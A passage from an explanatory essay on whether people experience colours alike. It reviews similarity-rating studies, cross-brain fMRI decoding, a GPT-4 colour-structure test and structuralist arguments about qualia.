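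The argument has the same structure as the one about Invert and the strawberries, but it starts from a measured fact, which makes it harder to dismiss. It also makes one of the replies more attractive. Eyes don't need to register the exact shade of a lime to be useful, so it is much easier to accept that many people get it slightly wrong than that Invert gets every colour wrong all her life. A representationalist can therefore say that at most one of the two people sees the sample's exact shade, and that we may never know which.

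A small shift can also be hard to detect from similarity ratings alone. If colours were evenly spaced around a circle and all of Invert's were one step further round than Nonvert's, the distances between colours would be the same for both. Asking each of them which light looks pure green would still reveal the shift. So two people could match perfectly in the kind of structure Kawakita and colleagues measured and still differ in other reports about colours.

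Simoncelli, Charkhtab Basim and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in focal colors and color naming*, describe two kinds of variation as well established. People differ over which sample looks pure red, and they differ over which samples they call "red". It remains uncertain how far the two kinds go together. If they are largely independent, calibration could bring people's words closer together without making their colour experiences more alike.

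### Children who are still learning colour words

If colour words shaped the similarity structure, children who are still learning those words should have a different structure from adults. Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study of adults and children as young as three. Participants rated the similarity of pairs drawn from nine colours on a four-point scale. The researchers belong to the Qualia Structure project (2025), a Japanese research programme that also includes Oizumi.

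The children came from Japan and China. According to BBC Science Focus' *We finally know whether people see colours differently, scientists say*, the researchers concluded that colour experience hardly differs between young children and adults, or between the two countries. They also reported subtle changes with age in how colours group into categories and in the contrast between warm and cool colours. In Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), Moriguchi says the study offers a new method for investigating young children's conscious experience.

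Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, dispute both the changes with age and the claim about experience. To test the changes, they simulated children by adding errors to adults' answers from the study. Simulated three-year-olds answered at random 20 per cent of the time, and twelve-year-olds 5 per cent. Each rating also varied more for younger children. The simulated children showed the same changes with age as the real ones.

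Random errors can look like development because errors at the bottom of a rating scale can only raise the average. Suppose that adults always rate the similarity of red and blue as 1 on a scale from 1 to 4. A young child who agrees but answers at random 20 per cent of the time will average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3, since random answers average 2.5. An older child who answers at random 5 per cent of the time will average about 1.08. Red and blue would then seem to grow less alike as children get older, even if the children's experience of the two colours had not changed.

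This criticism weakens the evidence that colour experience changes in childhood, but not the finding that children resemble adults. Bosten and Franklin reproduced the children's results by starting from adult answers, so the data are what we would expect if three-year-olds shared the adults' structure and paid less attention. That fits the two later studies of people with separate words for light and dark blue, which found that the words had no effect on how well people told blues apart. However, this much noise could hide a small effect of learning colour words, and many three-year-olds already know several.

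Bosten and Franklin's objection to the claim about experience also applies to Kawakita and colleagues' study. Models of basic signals early in the visual system can account well for people's similarity ratings. Colour signals pass through many stages, from the cones to widespread areas of the cortex, and a difference at any stage could affect the ratings. Bosten and Franklin conclude that similarity tasks can't isolate processes specific to qualia.

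They are right that ratings don't show which stage is responsible for a difference. But where a difference arises doesn't determine whether it is a difference in experience. Colour-blindness usually begins in the cones, and hardly anyone concludes from this that colour-blind people see red and green things the way everyone else does. The objection is more serious when two people's ratings agree. Their agreement might show only that their cones and early processing are similar, and the later stages, on which experience may also depend, could still differ.

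### Predicting colours from other people's brains

Brain scans can bypass ratings altogether. Researchers could already tell from a person's brain activity which colour that person was seeing, after recording the same person's responses to several colours. As PsyPost explains, it was unclear whether this would work from one brain to another. Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels, neuroscientists in Tübingen, tested it with 15 people in a study they published in September 2025:

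1. Each participant looked at black-and-white patterns in a scanner.
2. The researchers used these responses to line up the participants' brains, so that areas dealing with the same part of the visual field corresponded.
3. The participants then looked at red, green and yellow, each at two levels of brightness.
4. A program learned how the other participants' brains responded to each colour, and used this to predict which colour a further participant was seeing.

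The predictions succeeded. The researchers had lined up the brains without using colour, so they hadn't assumed that one person's response to red corresponds to another's. The result also ruled out the possibility, described in Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, that everybody's brain has its own unique pattern of responses to colours. Jenny Bosten, a vision scientist and one of Moriguchi's critics, told *Nature* she was surprised to learn that brain cells are biased towards certain colours, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

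In the example of agents P and Q, an engineer opened both cases and found that red raised the voltage on a different wire in each. Bannert and Bartels made a similar comparison of people's visual cortices and found that red has much the same effect in each person. Their method could in principle detect someone with exchanged cone pigments. If red things affected her visual cortex as green things affect other people's, the program would predict "green" whenever she looked at a tomato.

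But a sample of 15 people is too small to show how common such cases are. Even if Piantanida's estimate were correct and all 15 were men, the chance that at least one had the swap would be only about 2 per cent. A scanner also measures the combined activity of many cells, so two people could produce similar scans even if their individual cells behaved differently.

Brains also differ in how they process colour. Bartels points out that the brain always takes the lighting into account when it works out a colour, and that people's brains sometimes do this differently. This explains why some people saw a blue and black dress in a famous 2015 photograph while others saw a white and gold one. They discovered the disagreement because they described the same image with different colour words.

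The result does not settle whether similar brain activity means similar experience, and *Science News* sums up the two neuroscientists' answer as "a resounding maybe". People who think that qualia depend on the brain can treat it as evidence that red looks much the same to most people, which is the kind of evidence the verificationist argued was impossible. A critic can still ask why the same activity should go with the same quale in different people, but anyone who assumes that similar brains give rise to swapped experiences would need a reason too.

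### From the same structure to the same experience

Kawakita and colleagues say only that their typical participants' reds are "relationally equivalent", which means that red has the same place among the other colours. They warn against inferring from this that red looks the same to different people. They regard a matching structure as necessary for having the same experiences, but say it may not be sufficient.

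They illustrate this with a test that some of them ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, and reported in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (preprint 2023, journal version 2024). GPT-4 estimated how similar the 93 colours are from codes for the amounts of red, green and blue light a screen should emit. The structure of its estimates matched that of people with typical colour vision, with 91.4 per cent of the colours paired correctly, according to a summary on the website blu3mo. It didn't match that of colour-blind people, for whom the figure was about 1 per cent.

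The researchers don't conclude that GPT-4 has colour experiences like ours. Far more capable models have since replaced it, but one system that has the structure and probably lacks the experience is enough for the argument. GPT-4 learned from sighted people's writing, so it could have picked up the standard arrangement of colours much as Bimler thinks blind people do. Gokan and Shapiro's results with networks suggest that part of such an arrangement can also be learned from pictures alone.

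The GPT-4 result therefore shows that matching structures alone don't establish matching experiences, but the human results are still useful evidence. Two people with matching structures also have similar eyes and brains, and neither learned to rate colours by reading about them. These similarities are a reason to think that their experiences are alike. Their matching structures strengthen that reason, because if tomatoes looked very different to one of them, some of their ratings would probably differ too.

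How much the measurements show depends on the kind of difference between people's colour experiences. Keith Allen quotes *New Scientist* as calling work by Tsuchiya, Oizumi and colleagues "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same subjective experiences of colour. Allen thinks this is a mistake. According to the introduction to his essay, he objects that if red looks different to two people, every other colour must also look different to them, and that this could be true even if their experiences have the same structure.

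If red were the only colour that looked different to Invert, it would be closer to some colours than it is for Nonvert and further from others, and her ratings for pink and orange would reveal the difference. But if all her colours differed from his in a coordinated way, the distances between her colours might be the same as the distances between his. Palmer's example of someone whose colours are all duller is one such case, and a swap in a symmetrical colour space is another. The studies of matching are therefore good evidence against isolated differences but much weaker evidence against wholesale ones. This suits Allen's purpose, because the inverted spectrum is a wholesale difference.

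Allen takes the researchers to hold that people with the same structure have identical experiences, but Kawakita and colleagues claim less than that in their paper. His point is still a fair criticism of the newspaper version, and it can also be used against the other half of the hypothesis. If the relations between colours make each experience what it is, then a change in one colour changes them all. A colour-blind woman's experience of blue would differ from her sister's merely because red and green are closer together for her, even if the sky looked the same to both. The failed matching between typical and colour-blind groups doesn't support such a strong claim, because the program looks for the best fit for all 93 colours together, so trouble with the reds and greens can spoil the matching of the blues as well.

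Some of the researchers have a more ambitious reason for concentrating on relations, based on the Yoneda lemma, a theorem in the branch of mathematics called category theory. Roughly, the lemma is that an object's relations to all other objects of its kind determine it completely, except for differences that don't affect any of those relations. If this applies to qualia, a full account of how red is related to every other experience would describe red completely.

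But the theorem applies to qualia only if experiences have no features beyond their relations to one another. The theorem can't establish this, and Shoemaker and other believers in inversion deny it. The exception in the theorem is also the one they care about. Hendren and colleagues mention a further difficulty, which the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928, that a structure by itself is very easy to satisfy. Given any 93 pebbles, we could number them and call two pebbles "close" whenever the colours with the same numbers are close. The pebbles would then have the structure of human colour experience. To rule them out, we have to specify that the relation is real similarity between experiences, which goes beyond structure.

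Hendren and colleagues, who work on integrated information theory, think this theory of consciousness can supply what is missing. It identifies each experience with a structure of causes and effects within part of the brain. On this theory, the experience of red has an inner structure that introspection can't reveal, and its likeness to orange results from that structure. Researchers could then compare the inner structures of two people's experiences of red directly, instead of comparing only how red is related to other colours. Nobody has yet worked out what the inner structure of red is. Hendren and colleagues call it a "color kernel", which they describe as just a placeholder name for now, and propose using people's similarity ratings to help find the structure.
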